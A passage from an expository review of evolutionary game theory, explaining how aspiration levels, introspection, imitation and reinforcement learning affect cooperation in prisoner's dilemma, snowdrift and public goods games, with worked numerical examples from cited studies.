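and cooperation can be the majority choice in a prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game this requires A_D − A_C > c, so defectors must expect more than cooperators do, by a margin larger than the cost of cooperating. This still holds on every network. But lowering a cooperator's aspiration by some amount has exactly the same effect as paying the cooperator that much extra. A margin greater than c therefore amounts to assuming that cooperating is worth more than it costs, perhaps because people feel good about having done it. Whether they do is a question for psychology, and the model takes the answer as given.

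### Strict players get stuck

When players respond strongly to payoffs, the outcome again depends on the aspiration level and the population's history. *Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) covers large well-mixed populations at every level of noise, including none. Its prisoner's dilemma is a donation game with a benefit of 1.5 and a cost of 0.5 (R = 1, S = −0.5, T = 1.5, P = 0).

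In this game a cooperator earns 1.5x − 0.5 on average and a defector 1.5x. Suppose that A = 0.3 and that players are strict, so they switch if and only if their payoff is below A. Cooperators are then content when at least 53% of the population cooperates, and defectors when at least 20% does. The final share of cooperators depends on the initial share. If 90% cooperate at the start, everyone is content and nothing changes. If 50% cooperate at the start, only the defectors are content, so cooperators defect until 20% are left. Below 20%, the defectors are dissatisfied too, and because there are about four times as many of them, more players switch to cooperation than away from it and the share rises back to 20%.

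A higher aspiration level makes the frozen states harder to sustain, and they give way suddenly.

| Cooperators at the start | Highest A at which the population stays frozen | Cooperators once A is just above that |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.35 | none |
| 50% | 0.25 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.85 | 50% |

Populations that are not frozen end up with a cooperator share of A/1.5 when A is between 0 and 0.75, and one half when A is higher, because then nobody is satisfied and everyone keeps switching. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues conclude that aspiration promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, in the sense that it raises the share of cooperators from zero towards one half, but no further. A majority of players cooperate only if a majority did so at the start and aspirations are modest.

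With a little noise, the frozen states become temporary, but they can last a very long time. In the example with A = 0.3 and 90% cooperators, each cooperator's payoff is 0.55 above the aspiration level. Under the Fermi form of the rule, such a player switches about once in 250 turns at K = 0.1 and once in 60,000 turns at K = 0.05. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues compare their shorter runs, of 200 time units, with the length of a typical experiment on people. At low noise, the population after 200 time units still looked much as it would with no noise. Cooperation dropped to a level that no longer depended on the start only in far longer runs. An experimenter who saw a steady 60% of people cooperating would have trouble telling whether that was an equilibrium or still reflected the first round.

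The eventual share of cooperators depends on A. For the same game at K = 0.1, solving the balance equation gives 12% cooperators at A = 0, 25% at A = 0.3, 37% at A = 0.6 and 50% at A = 1.5. The weak-selection formula doesn't include A and would give a negative share for all four values of A.

Strict players fare better in the snowdrift game. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues use S = 0.5 and T = 1.5, which corresponds to r = 0.5. A cooperator then earns 0.5 + 0.5x, which is at least as much as a defector earns when x is one half or less. As long as A is below 0.75, cooperators are satisfied whenever defectors are. If too few players cooperate, the defectors become dissatisfied first and start to cooperate, and once the share of cooperators reaches A/1.5, nobody changes strategy. So cooperation can rise but never collapses as it does in the prisoner's dilemma.

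With more noise, they find that the share hardly depends on A except in a narrow range around 0.75. The exception arises because they divide each player's gap between payoff and aspiration by the largest gap possible for that player's strategy. Cooperators' payoffs vary less than defectors' in this game, so near A = 0.75 this scaling magnifies cooperators' satisfaction or disappointment several times more than defectors'. Without the scaling, the argument about ½ and 1 − r gives a share of exactly one half when r = 0.5.

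They also found abrupt jumps as the noise increased, in games where two players who choose alike are both satisfied and two who choose differently are not. With little noise, the population in such a game can settle near full defection, near full cooperation, or at half cooperators. In one example, when the noise parameter passed about 0.18, the two extreme states vanished and the population jumped to half cooperators. Neither the prisoner's dilemma nor the snowdrift game has this payoff pattern, but the result shows how much a theory built around β ≈ 0 can leave out.

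### Turning the response to satisfaction around

Satisfied-Stay, Unsatisfied-Shift treats cooperation and defection alike. Lim and Wittek searched the sixteen strict rules for a more psychologically plausible one, in which satisfied and unsatisfied players act differently and satisfied players avoid the cost of cooperating. They reason that a cooperator who is doing well enough can stop cooperating and expect to still do well enough. Only "Satisfied-Defect, Unsatisfied-Cooperate" has both properties.

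Under this rule the player's current strategy matters only through the payoff. Whoever gets a turn cooperates next with probability 1/(1 + exp[β(π − A)]), the probability of being dissatisfied. When half the population cooperates, the average payoff is M = (R + S + T + P)/4, and for small β

x ≈ ½ + β(A − M)/4

Cooperators are the majority when A exceeds M, even in a prisoner's dilemma. In the donation game with b = 1, which Lim and Wittek analyse, M is (1 − c)/2. A higher cost c therefore lowers M and raises cooperation, because it leaves more players dissatisfied.

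The rule raises cooperation when payoffs are low and lowers it when they are high. Suppose b = 1, c = 0.1 and A = 0.8, and players follow the rule almost strictly. If fewer than 80% cooperate, everyone earns less than 0.8 and cooperates. If more than 90% cooperate, everyone earns more than 0.8 and defects. Cooperation settles between these levels, at 85% by Lim and Wittek's approximation. Cooperators then earn 0.75, just below the aspiration level, and defectors earn 0.85, just above it.

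Nearly full cooperation is also possible, but only if the aspiration level A exceeds 1 − c/2. When everyone cooperates, each player earns only 1 − c, so, oddly, they cooperate because they are all dissatisfied with their payoffs.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Population Games With an Aspiration-Based Learning Rule*, propose the opposite rule, "Satisfied-Cooperate, Unsatisfied-Defect". Under weak selection they find one and the same condition for cooperation to be the majority choice in finite well-mixed, infinite well-mixed and structured populations. The coin-toss argument explains why, since it doesn't depend on what satisfied players go on to do. With a single aspiration level for everybody, the share is

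x ≈ ½ + β(M − A)/4

which is the mirror image of Lim and Wittek's.

Strict players behave quite differently under the two rules. Satisfaction now leads to cooperation, which leads to more satisfaction. With b = 1, c = 0.1 and A = 0.3, a population that starts with more than 40% cooperators reaches full cooperation, and one that starts with fewer than 30% reaches full defection.

Wang and colleagues report that their rule promotes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma more than the alternative aspiration rules do. Under weak selection with a shared aspiration level, it can produce more cooperation than Lim and Wittek's rule only when A is below M. Above M, Lim and Wittek's rule produces more. Populations with high aspirations therefore cooperate more if dissatisfaction leads players to cooperate, while those with low aspirations cooperate more if satisfaction does.

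Unlike the ordinary rule, both rules can produce a cooperating majority in the prisoner's dilemma without a lucky start. This is because they link a mood directly to cooperation, while the ordinary rule links it only to whether a player changes strategy. The direct link is an assumption about people, and the result is only as reliable as that assumption.

### Asking what the other choice would have paid

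Self-evaluators give up a strategy without checking whether the other one is better. Under the rule introduced by Couto et al. (2022) in *Introspection dynamics*, a player compares the payoff from a round with the payoff the other action would have brought if everyone else had acted the same way, and switches with the Fermi probability for that difference. The formula is the same as for self-evaluators, with the imagined payoff in place of A. The player doesn't need to know what others earn, but does need to know the rules of the game and how many of the others cooperated.

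In the donation game, switching from cooperation to defection gains c whatever the other player does, so the comparison always comes out the same. Foster, Knight and Krapohl (2026), in *Introspection Dynamics with Mutation in Additive Games*, show that each player then cooperates with probability

1/(1 + e^(βc))

independently of everyone else. With c = 0.5 this is 38% at β = 1 and under 1% at β = 10. For small β it is about ½ − βc/4, which is twice as far below one half as the self-evaluator's ½ − βc/8. Introspective players are better informed than self-evaluators, and in the prisoner's dilemma they use the information to defect more.

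Foster and colleagues also allow for players with different costs and for random changes of strategy. In one of their examples, two players with β = 5 face costs of 0.6 and 0.1, and their random changes lead to defection three times as often as to cooperation. The first cooperates about 9% of the time and the second about 35%. The formula also covers the public goods game, where a player who contributes α gets mα/N back from that contribution. If random changes favour neither strategy, that player contributes more than half the time if and only if m exceeds N.

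In the snowdrift game, the other player's choice does affect the comparison. In a large well-mixed population, the imagined payoff is what the other strategy earns on average, so for large β introspective players approach the same cooperation level, 1 − r, as imitators. Two players who only meet each other cannot reach such a mixture. *Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2026) gives the long-run frequencies when both players have the same β. With the rescaled payoffs, the outcomes "both cooperate", "only the first cooperates", "only the second cooperates" and "neither cooperates" occur in the proportions e^(−βr) : 1 : 1 : e^(−β(1 − r)). At r = 1/3 and β = 5, in 90% of rounds one driver shovels while the other sits in the car, in 8% both shovel, and in 2% neither does.

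### The ceiling on imitation

In *The Cooperation Ceiling*, Foster and colleagues compare imitation with two other rules, introspection and ordinary self-evaluation. They prove that imitation cannot hold average cooperation above one half if defectors always out-earn cooperators. The theorem applies to any number of players with any mixture of payoffs, but it needs four assumptions.

- In every state that contains both strategies, the worst-paid defector earns more than the best-paid cooperator.
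- The update rule uses only the payoffs players are earning now. A strategy becomes more attractive when those who use it earn more, and less attractive when the others do.
- Neither the rule nor random mutation favours one strategy as such.
- If all payoffs were equal, a population that starts with more cooperators would not tend to have fewer after the next update.

The Fermi rule and the Moran process both meet the last three. The Moran process is an older rule in which a randomly chosen player adopts the strategy of someone picked with probability proportional to payoff.

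The proof compares the real population with an imaginary one in which everyone receives the lowest payoff of any defector. This raises every cooperator's payoff and raises no defector's, so switches to cooperation become more likely and switches to defection less likely. The two strategies differ only in name in the imaginary population, so cooperators make up exactly half of it on average. If both populations start in the same state and use matched random draws, the real one never has more cooperators than the imaginary one, so its average share of cooperators cannot exceed one half.

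The theorem is most striking where cooperation is in everyone's interest. Suppose that eight people can each pay 1 into a pot, which is multiplied by m = 12 and shared equally. When four people pay, the pot grows to 48 and everybody receives 6, so contributors are left with 5 and free-riders with 6. A free-rider who paid in would raise the pot to 60 and end up with 6.5. But a free-rider who imitates others sees only that contributors have less, and keeps the money. Foster and colleagues find that introspection and self-evaluation do lead to majority cooperation in this case.

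They tested all four rules in many public goods games with two to eight players, varying the contributions, the multiplier, the mutation rate, the aspiration level and β.

| Rule | Settings tried | Cooperation above one half when m < N | Cooperation above one half when m > N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moran process | 28,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Fermi imitation | 28,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Introspection | 28,000 | 0% | 90% |
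| Self-evaluation | 280,000 | 0% | 90% |

The missing 10% almost certainly come from β = 0, one of the ten values in the sweep, where players ignore payoffs and cooperation averages exactly one half. So cooperation exceeds one half in essentially every setting where contributing raises the contributor's own payoff, and in no other setting. When m is below N, the game is a true social dilemma, and neither judging one's own payoff nor imitation produces a cooperating majority. This agrees with the balance equation, under which cooperation among self-evaluators stays below one half in every prisoner's dilemma.

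The escape is also weaker for self-evaluation than it looks in the table. Foster and colleagues simulated groups of up to 100 with m = 1.3N. Cooperation stayed clearly above one half at every group size among introspective players, but only just above it among self-evaluators, by a margin that shrank as the group grew. This is probably because the aspiration level rose in proportion to N while β stayed at 2. In large groups, typical payoffs fell so far short of the aspiration level that nearly everyone wanted to switch, whichever strategy they were using, so contributing lost its advantage. In the small groups too, cooperation with m > N peaked at an intermediate A and fell back towards one half when A was higher.

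The first assumption limits the theorem's scope. The assumption fails in a snowdrift population with few cooperators, where cooperators earn more than defectors, so the share of cooperators under imitation can settle above one half. It can also fail in the prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, because a cooperator inside a cluster can earn more than the defectors along the cluster's edge. It holds in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma, where everyone faces nearly the same mixture of opponents and no cooperator can earn more than a defector.

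### When sensitivity to payoffs can evolve

All of these results take β as given, and the outcome often depends on whether it is small or large. Couto and colleagues ask which values would survive if β were inherited. In their model, players meet in pairs and play one game many times. Each player has their own β and adjusts their actions by introspection. Players with higher average payoffs leave more offspring, who inherit their parent's β, occasionally with a small change.

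In most prisoner's dilemmas β rises without limit. In the donation game, this happens because the partner's behaviour doesn't depend on the player's own, so a higher β only makes the player pay the cost c less often. Since this is true for everyone, the whole population becomes more sensitive, defects more and earns less. The exceptions are games in which defecting gains little against a cooperator and much more against a defector. In these games, a player who occasionally cooperates makes the partner more likely to cooperate too, which can be worth the cost.

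In many snowdrift games β stops at a finite value. Couto and colleagues use an example with R = 1, S = 0.1, T = 1.5 and P = 0, in which each player would prefer the other to shovel. Suppose one player has β = 2, the other has β = 16, and the less sensitive one is shovelling alone for a payoff of 0.1. Stopping would lower that player's payoff by only 0.1, so they stop with probability 0.45 whenever they reconsider. The sensitive player, who responds even to a small loss, then soon starts shovelling. The roles rarely reverse, because shovelling would now lower the less sensitive player's payoff from 1.5 to 1, and they start with probability only 0.27. The less sensitive player therefore gets the better deal.

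This works only against a partner who responds to payoffs, so the advantage disappears if everybody is erratic. In the example, the population settles at β = 5.58, where a newcomer does no better by being more or less sensitive to payoffs. This corresponds to K ≈ 0.18 in units of R, and at that noise level neither weak selection nor strict choice is a good approximation.

Couto and colleagues find such a stopping point for every snowdrift game in which T − R is greater than S − P, or r > ½ with the rescaled payoffs. When r is below ½, a second condition they give also fails, and β keeps rising. So learning stays noisy in the snowdrift games where self-evaluators mostly defect.

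Four other learning rules also led to finite sensitivities in some games, most often in those with more than one equilibrium. But the mechanism depends on one player being able to provoke a reaction from another, which should get harder as groups grow. Couto and colleagues found all the same patterns in public goods games, but the examples they show have only three players.

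## Learning within a repeated game, with aspirations passed on by imitation

In most of the models so far, a player's choice hardly affects what that player earns later, because the population is large. But when two people deal only with each other and one stops cooperating, the other's payoff falls, the other reacts, and the first player's payoff changes in turn. In 2002, Macy and Flache studied pairs of Bush–Mosteller learners who play the same game with each other repeatedly, each adjusting their probability of cooperating, p, after every round.

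### How a pair locks into cooperation

Izquierdo and colleagues replicated the model. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which both players have aspiration level A = 2 and learning rate l = 0.5. The largest possible gap between payoff and aspiration is 2, so the stimulus is half the actual gap, and the learning rate halves each step in p.

| Outcome for a player | Payoff | Stimulus | Effect on p |
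|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | +0.5 | rises a quarter of the way to 1 |
| Both defect | 1 | −0.5 | rises a quarter of the way to 1 |
| Only this player cooperates | 0 | −1 | halves |
| Only the partner cooperates | 4 | +1 | halves |

With these numbers, both players become more likely to cooperate whenever they act alike. Whenever they act differently, both become less likely to, because the exploited player is disappointed with cooperation and the exploiter is pleased with defection. Two players who start with the same p therefore always have the same p. On average it changes in each round by

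(1 − p)(1 − 2p − 2p²)/4

which is zero at p = 1 and at p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37.

These are examples of the two kinds of equilibrium that Macy and Flache described. The equilibrium at p = 0.37 is self-correcting, also called self-limiting. When the players cooperate more than this, one of them exploits the other more often and p falls. When they cooperate less, joint defection disappoints them more often and p rises. The equilibrium at p = 1 is self-reinforcing, because both players earn 3 every round and have no reason to change.

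Near p = 1, p usually rises even though its average change is negative. At p = 0.9 the players act alike in 82% of rounds, which raises p to 0.925, and differently in the other 18%, which lowers it to 0.45, so the average change is −0.06. A pair can therefore reach full cooperation if it goes long enough without a mismatch, which Macy and Flache called stochastic collusion. Starting from 0.37, a run of matching choices takes p to 0.52, 0.64, 0.73, 0.80, 0.85, 0.89 and then 0.92, and each step makes a mismatch less likely. A pair at 0.37 has only about a 1.8% chance of never mismatching again, but most failures come within a few rounds, and the pair can then try again. From 0.9, the chance that both cooperate in every round from then on is 44%.

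Izquierdo and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs, and after 512 rounds nearly all of them were almost certain to cooperate. At the lower learning rate l = 1/16, the pairs' cooperation probabilities were still clustered around 0.37 after more than two million rounds. The equilibrium is the same, since l only scales the steps, but getting from 0.37 to 0.9 without a setback takes 58 matching rounds in a row instead of 7. Mathematically, slow learners also end up cooperating, but it would take longer than any real pair could live.

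### The window of aspiration levels

Full cooperation is self-reinforcing only if R satisfies both players, so A must be below R. A must also be above the payoff a player can guarantee by choosing the safer action. This is P in the prisoner's dilemma, where a defector never earns less, and S in the snowdrift game, where a cooperator never earns less. When A is between these limits, joint cooperation is the only outcome that satisfies both players, and Izquierdo and colleagues report that the pair converges to it with probability 1.

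| Game | Aspiration levels that lead to joint cooperation |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma above (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0) | 1 < A < 3 |
| Chicken with T = 4, R = 3, S = 1, P = 0 | 1 < A < 3 |
| Donation game | 0 < A < b − c |
| Snowdrift game, rescaled | 1 − r < A < 1 |

As the cost of cooperating rises, the window narrows in the donation game but widens in the snowdrift game, where its width is r. When the cost of shovelling is low, even a driver who does all of it may be content, and the pair can settle into a pattern where one always shovels and the other never does. A higher cost makes the lone shoveller more likely to be dissatisfied, which breaks up this pattern.

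For the chicken game in the table, with A = 2, the same calculation gives a self-correcting equilibrium at p = 0.5, compared with 0.37 in the prisoner's dilemma, so a lucky run starts from a better position.

When aspirations are above the window, no outcome satisfies both players, so they never settle. When aspirations are below it, players in the prisoner's dilemma can also get stuck in joint defection. With A = 0.5, for example, joint defection gives each player a payoff of 1, which satisfies both. Izquierdo and colleagues found that pairs starting at p = 0.9 ended in joint cooperation about 70% of the time and in joint defection about 30%.

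Occasional mistakes then undermine joint cooperation but not joint defection. If one of two committed defectors cooperates by accident, that player earns 0 and goes back to defecting, while the other earns 4 and becomes more committed to defecting. If one of two committed cooperators defects by accident, both become less likely to cooperate. With A = 0.5 and rare mistakes, the pair therefore spends nearly all its time in joint defection in the long run, wherever it started.

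Inside the window, mistakes only interrupt cooperation. If each player errs once in 1,000 rounds, a mistake occurs about every 500 rounds. The pair soon recovers at l = 0.5 but usually takes much longer at l = 0.25.

### Aspirations that follow experience

A fixed aspiration level raises the question of why it should lie inside the window. If players get used to what they earn, it could move there without help. The usual formula is

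new A = (1 − λ)A + λ × payoff

where λ is the speed of adjustment. At λ = 0 the aspiration level never changes, and at λ = 1 it equals the previous payoff. Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues (1998) proved that two such players end up cooperating most of the time if aspirations move slowly enough and are subject to rare random shocks. Their players, unlike Macy and Flache's, keep their action whenever it satisfies them.

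Masuda and Nakamura (2011), in *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, asked whether this can happen in a reasonable time. They used payoffs of T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and the tanh version of the Bush–Mosteller rule. (They write β for the sensitivity h, and h for λ.) Cooperation was common when λ was small and h was above about 2.7. At h = 2.7, a payoff 1 below the aspiration level gives a stimulus of about −0.99, so players nearly always repeat a satisfactory action and drop an unsatisfactory one.

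A learner this sensitive with a fixed aspiration level between P and R is practically playing win-stay, lose-shift, also known as Pavlov. This strategy repairs mistakes quickly. Suppose λ = 0.1 and a pair has cooperated for so long that both aspiration levels are 3. One player defects by accident and earns 5, while the other earns 0. The first is pleased with defecting and the second is disappointed with cooperating, so both defect in the next round and earn 1. This is below their aspiration levels, which are now 3.2 and 2.7, so both return to cooperating.

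If λ = 1, the repair fails. The exploited player's payoff rises from 0 to 1, so that player keeps defecting.

Adjustment can also be too slow. In games of 1,000 rounds, the outcome depended on the initial aspiration level unless λ exceeded about 0.03. At lower values, a player who started outside the window often stayed there until the game ended.

Masuda and Nakamura also gave Macy and Flache's version a moving aspiration level, and it produced much less cooperation. They attribute this to its weaker stimulus, which stays well short of −1 and 1 in many rounds, so a single outcome often has little effect on the next choice. Their own learners cooperated at a high rate within 100 rounds and did fairly well even when players made errors 10% of the time. These learners respond to how disappointing joint defection is, but the introspective players of Couto and colleagues respond to what defection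 would have earned them, and greater sensitivity led them to defect more in the donation game.

The learners also avoid being exploited. With λ = 0.3, h = 3 and a 2% error rate, they hardly ever cooperated with a player who always defects, and so earned about 1 per round, the most anyone can get from such an opponent. They earned more than 4.5 per round by exploiting a player who always cooperates. Against tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, they cooperated about half the time and earned about 2.5, less than the 3 they would have earned from steady cooperation. Against a more forgiving version, which cooperates after a third of defections, they earned about 3.

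### Passing aspirations on

*Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* (Tanabe and Masuda, 2012) combines this kind of learning with imitation. During a generation, each player judges only their own payoffs. Between generations, players use the Fermi rule to copy others who earned more. They copy the initial aspiration level, A₁, and the speed of adjustment, λ, but not the probability of cooperating or the aspiration level that the other player had reached by learning. The sensitivity, h, is fixed at 3 for every player.

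Every generation, each of the 500 players plays 200 rounds against every other player. The payoffs are T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. Players start against each opponent with an aspiration level of A₁ and the intention to defect. They do the opposite of what they intend 2% of the time. The program then picks two players, and one copies the other with the Fermi probability at β = 1, based on average payoff per round. The copier's A₁ and λ also change at random by up to 0.05 and 0.01, respectively. At most one player changes per generation, which is partly why the generation counts below are so large.

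At the start, nobody learns (λ = 0) and every A₁ is between −1 and 0, so players are content with any payoff and keep defecting. Tanabe and Masuda first worked out whether such a population could reach cooperation by changing A₁ alone. For strict players with a fixed aspiration level, there are five cases:

| Aspiration level | When the player changes action |
|---|---|
| Below 0 | Never |
| 0 to 2 | After cooperating with a defector |
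| 2 to 4 | After cooperating with a defector, or after joint defection |
| 4 to 5 | Always, except after exploiting a cooperator |
| Above 5 | Always |

Players in the third row play win-stay, lose-shift and cooperate with each other, but a single one cannot spread among players in the second row. After joint defection it tries cooperation, earns 0 and goes back to defecting, while its opponent keeps defecting. Without errors, it would average 1 per round. Occasional errors start spells of joint cooperation, which account for about a fifth of the rounds and raise its average to 1.6. Second-row players earn more than that, 2 per round, from one another.

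In general, this obstacle exists when 3P > R + 2S, which is b < 3c in the donation game. A population of win-stay, lose-shift players can keep out satisfied defectors if 2R > T + P, or b > 2c. In the donation game, then, learning is needed to reach this kind of cooperation only when the benefit is between two and three times the cost.

Learning lets players overcome the obstacle through a mistake. In one example, two strict players with λ = 0.1 have defected together for so long that their aspiration levels have settled just under 2. The first player then cooperates by accident.

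| Round | First player | Second player | Payoffs | Aspiration levels afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates by mistake | Defects | 0 and 5 | 1.80 and 2.30 |
| 2 | Defects | Defects | 2 and 2 | 1.82 and 2.27 |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | 5 and 0 | 2.14 and 2.04 |
| 4 | Defects | Defects | 2 and 2 | 2.12 and 2.04 |
| 5 | Cooperates | Cooperates | 4 and 4 | 2.31 and 2.23 |

The second player's one gain of 5 raises that player's aspiration level, so joint defection is no longer satisfactory. That player then tries cooperating, which gives the first player a gain of 5 too. From then on, joint defection satisfies neither of them. Tanabe and Masuda show that this happens only if (1 − λ)² > (P − S)/(T − P), here λ below about 0.18. At λ = 0.3, the second player's aspiration level would fall to 1.84 after the third round, and joint defection would be satisfactory again. With h = 3 instead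 of strict choice, players do not always react to a small disappointment, so a pair may need several mistakes to escape joint defection.

In the simulations, λ rose first, passing 0.1 after about 25,700 generations on average, or about 51 updates per player. The initial aspiration level A₁ then rose slowly, because learners who start closer to 2 reach cooperation sooner. It passed 2 after about 376,000 generations, and in the run that Tanabe and Masuda describe in detail, players with A₁ between 2 and 4 then took over quickly. These players cooperate from an early round, whereas learners who start below 2 need about 100 of the 200 rounds to reach cooperation.

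These figures are averages of only five runs per setting. The second varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 151,000 generations, and was sensitive to the settings. It rose to about 915,000 when A₁ changed by at most 0.02 per copy, and one of those five runs had not reached that point after two million generations. With a 5% error rate it was about 695,000.

So selection did favour learning, but only once there were other learners. A single learner among players who never change has nobody to cooperate with. Two learners can cooperate with each other, but they meet in only one of each learner's 499 matches, which adds at most 0.004 to their average payoff. At β = 1, that raises the chance of being copied from 0.500 to 0.501, so learning must at first spread largely by chance.

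Once everyone's initial aspiration level lies inside the window, learning makes little difference. λ then dropped and afterwards drifted at random. When Tanabe and Masuda subtracted a learning cost proportional to λ from each player's payoff, λ rose, then fell and stayed low. Biologists call this pattern the Baldwin effect, in which individuals first learn a useful behaviour and evolution later makes it inborn. It appeared in all five runs as long as the cost per unit of λ was below 15. At a cost of 10, a player with λ = 0.1 gives up 1 point of an average payoff between 2 and 4, so learning can lead to cooperation even when it takes a large share of the payoff.

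The upper limit that Foster and colleagues proved for imitation applies to populations where players copy cooperation or defection itself and defectors always earn more. It does not apply to this population, because players here copy a way of learning, and those who cooperate most with one another earn the most.

All the players in this model learn selfishly, though, and evolution can change only how they do so. McAvoy and colleagues (2022) let learning rules compete more freely and found that selfish learning was unstable in most of the classical two-player repeated games. When selection acted on long-run payoffs, it favoured learners who also cared about what the other player received. A population like Tanabe and Masuda's might therefore keep evolving if players could inherit a concern for others.

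### Unequal partners

In the models so far, all players face the same payoffs. In *Cooperation among unequal players with aspiration-driven learning*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2024) studied repeated games between players who differ in endowment (how much they have available to contribute) and productivity (how much each contribution is worth). Reciprocity is harder between unequal players because one may have little influence over the other. Chen and colleagues compared learners who seek a strategy that meets their aspirations with learners who follow payoffs and need to know other players' strategies. Aspiration-driven learning produced more cooperation over a wide range of inequality. High aspirations helped when the more productive players also had the larger endowments.

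The window of aspiration levels suggests a reason. Suppose one player has 4 units and the other has 1. Each either contributes everything or keeps everything, and they share the proceeds equally. A unit is worth 1.8 if the richer player contributes it and 1.2 if the poorer one does. If both contribute, the pot is 8.4 and each gets 4.2. If neither does, they keep 4 and 1. A player who keeps everything while the other contributes gets 4.6, so both are in a prisoner's dilemma. The poorer player's window runs from 1 to 4.2, but the richer player's only from 4 to 4.2. With an aspiration level below 4, the richer player is content to keep everything whatever the partner does. If both have the same aspiration level, it therefore has to be between 4 and 4.2 to fall in both windows.

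If the productivities are swapped, the pot is only 6.6 and each player gets 3.3. The richer player then prefers that nobody contributes, and the poorer player has no threat that would change this. Cooperation is worthwhile for both players in the original example because the richer one is also the more productive. Whether they learn to cooperate depends on their aspirations.

### How much depends on long encounters

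A pair of learners needs time to start cooperating. Macy and Flache's fast learners took up to 512 rounds, and Masuda and Nakamura's more sensitive ones did so in 100. In Tanabe and Masuda's population, learners with low initial aspirations cooperated only in roughly the second half of each 200-round match. If the matches had lasted 20 rounds, most would have ended before learning raised the players' payoffs, and selection would have favoured learning weakly at most.

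Sustaining cooperation takes fewer rounds than reaching it. Suppose everyone plays win-stay, lose-shift but defects in the first round, and nobody makes mistakes. With Tanabe and Masuda's payoffs, they earn 2 from each other in the first round and 4 in every later one. A satisfied defector who enters the population alternates between earning 2 and 5. The defector leads 7 to 6 after two rounds, is level at 14 after four, and is behind from the fifth round on. Mistakes make it harder for the population to keep defectors out. Tanabe and Masuda found that it could keep them out when matches were long and errors were few, but not in 200-round matches with a 10% error rate. Without errors, learners who start satisfied with joint defection never leave it, so cooperation needs an error rate above zero but low enough to keep defectors out.

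*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* reports similar conditions for temporal-difference learners, which estimate the long-term value of each action and do not use an aspiration level. Win-stay, lose-shift was a stable outcome for them only if they rarely experimented and gave enough weight to future rewards. Randomness in their learning also helped them find this strategy.

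Players in these models must also treat each partner separately. Tanabe and Masuda reset p and A for every new opponent, so each player in effect has 499 separate relationships. If players instead carried a single p and a single A from one opponent to the next, they would no longer face the reactions of the partners they had disappointed. The model would then resemble the well-mixed populations of self-evaluators, in which cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma stays below one half unless the players happen to start from favorable conditions.

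Learning from short-lived encounters is not always harmful, however. *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations (2021)* studies players who gradually adjust a whole strategy for the repeated game in whatever direction raises their own payoff. Players in stable pairs typically fail to reach the best outcome for the two of them. When players instead learned from short-lived encounters across a large population and had some choice of partner, the whole population could reach the best payoffs. Each encounter is still a repeated game, and only the time that two particular players spend learning from each other is short.

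## Imitating only when dissatisfied

Tanabe and Masuda's players learn from their own payoffs during a generation and imitate others between generations. The two rules can be combined more directly by having players imitate only when dissatisfied. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Win-Stay-Lose-Learn Promotes Cooperation in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, argue that people rarely change a strategy that serves them well, whereas most lattice models have players reconsider in nearly every round. Under their win-stay-lose-learn rule, a player compares its payoff with its aspiration level and looks at a neighbour only if the payoff falls short. A dissatisfied player may copy a neighbour who plays the same strategy and so keep its own, whereas under win-stay, lose-shift it would switch.

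### The rule and its results

Players on a square lattice play the weak prisoner's dilemma with their four neighbours, but not with themselves, and add up their payoffs. Each player aspires to a total payoff of 4A, where A is the aspiration level per game. A player who earns at least 4A keeps its strategy. Any other player picks a random neighbour and applies the Fermi rule with K = 0.1. Half of the players cooperate at the start, and all players update at once. The lattices have sides of 100 to 400.

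| A | Share of cooperators | Satisfied players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 for every b | all |
| 0.2 | 0.47 for every b | more than 90% |
| 0.4 | about 0.7 for b up to 1.6, low above that | most for b up to 1.6, then a sudden drop |
| 0.6 | nearly 1 for b up to 1.2 | most for b up to 1.2 |
| 0.8 | none, even for b only slightly above 1 | few |
| 2 | some, but only for b below 1.05 | none |

The last row is the ordinary Fermi model, because no player can earn 8 when b is below 2. Cooperation was highest for A between 0.5 and 0.75, where players want half to three quarters of what they would earn if everyone cooperated.

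### Where the jumps come from

A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours earns n, and a defector with the same neighbours earns nb. The cooperator is satisfied if n ≥ 4A and the defector if nb ≥ 4A. Since n is a whole number from 0 to 4, small changes in A or b usually make no difference to who is satisfied. The outcome can jump only where one of the conditions holds with equality, at

A = n/4 and b = 4A/n

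The first formula gives A = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Liu and colleagues saw jumps at all of these except A = 1, where too few cooperators remained for a jump to show. For A = 0.4, the second formula gives b = 1.6 at n = 1 and values below 1 for larger n. For A = 0.6, it gives 2.4, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6, and only 1.2 lies between 1 and 2. Cooperation dropped at b = 1.6 and b = 1.2 in the simulations.

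The same conditions give the number of cooperating neighbours a player needs in order to be satisfied.

| A | Cooperator needs | Defector needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 2 if b < 1.6, otherwise 1 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 3 if b < 1.2, otherwise 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 4 if b < 1.07, 3 if 1.07 ≤ b < 1.6, otherwise 2 |

At A = 0.4 and A = 0.6, cooperation is high as long as defectors need as many cooperating neighbours as cooperators do to be satisfied, and it falls once defectors need one fewer.

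The collapse of cooperation between A = 0.6 and A = 0.8 depends on how cooperators respond to a lone defector. A single defector inside a cluster of cooperators earns 4b, so ordinary Fermi imitators soon copy it. Its four neighbours earn 3 each. At A = 0.6 this exceeds their aspiration of 2.4, so they ignore the defector, however much it earns. At A = 0.8 their aspiration is 3.2, so they are dissatisfied and copy it.

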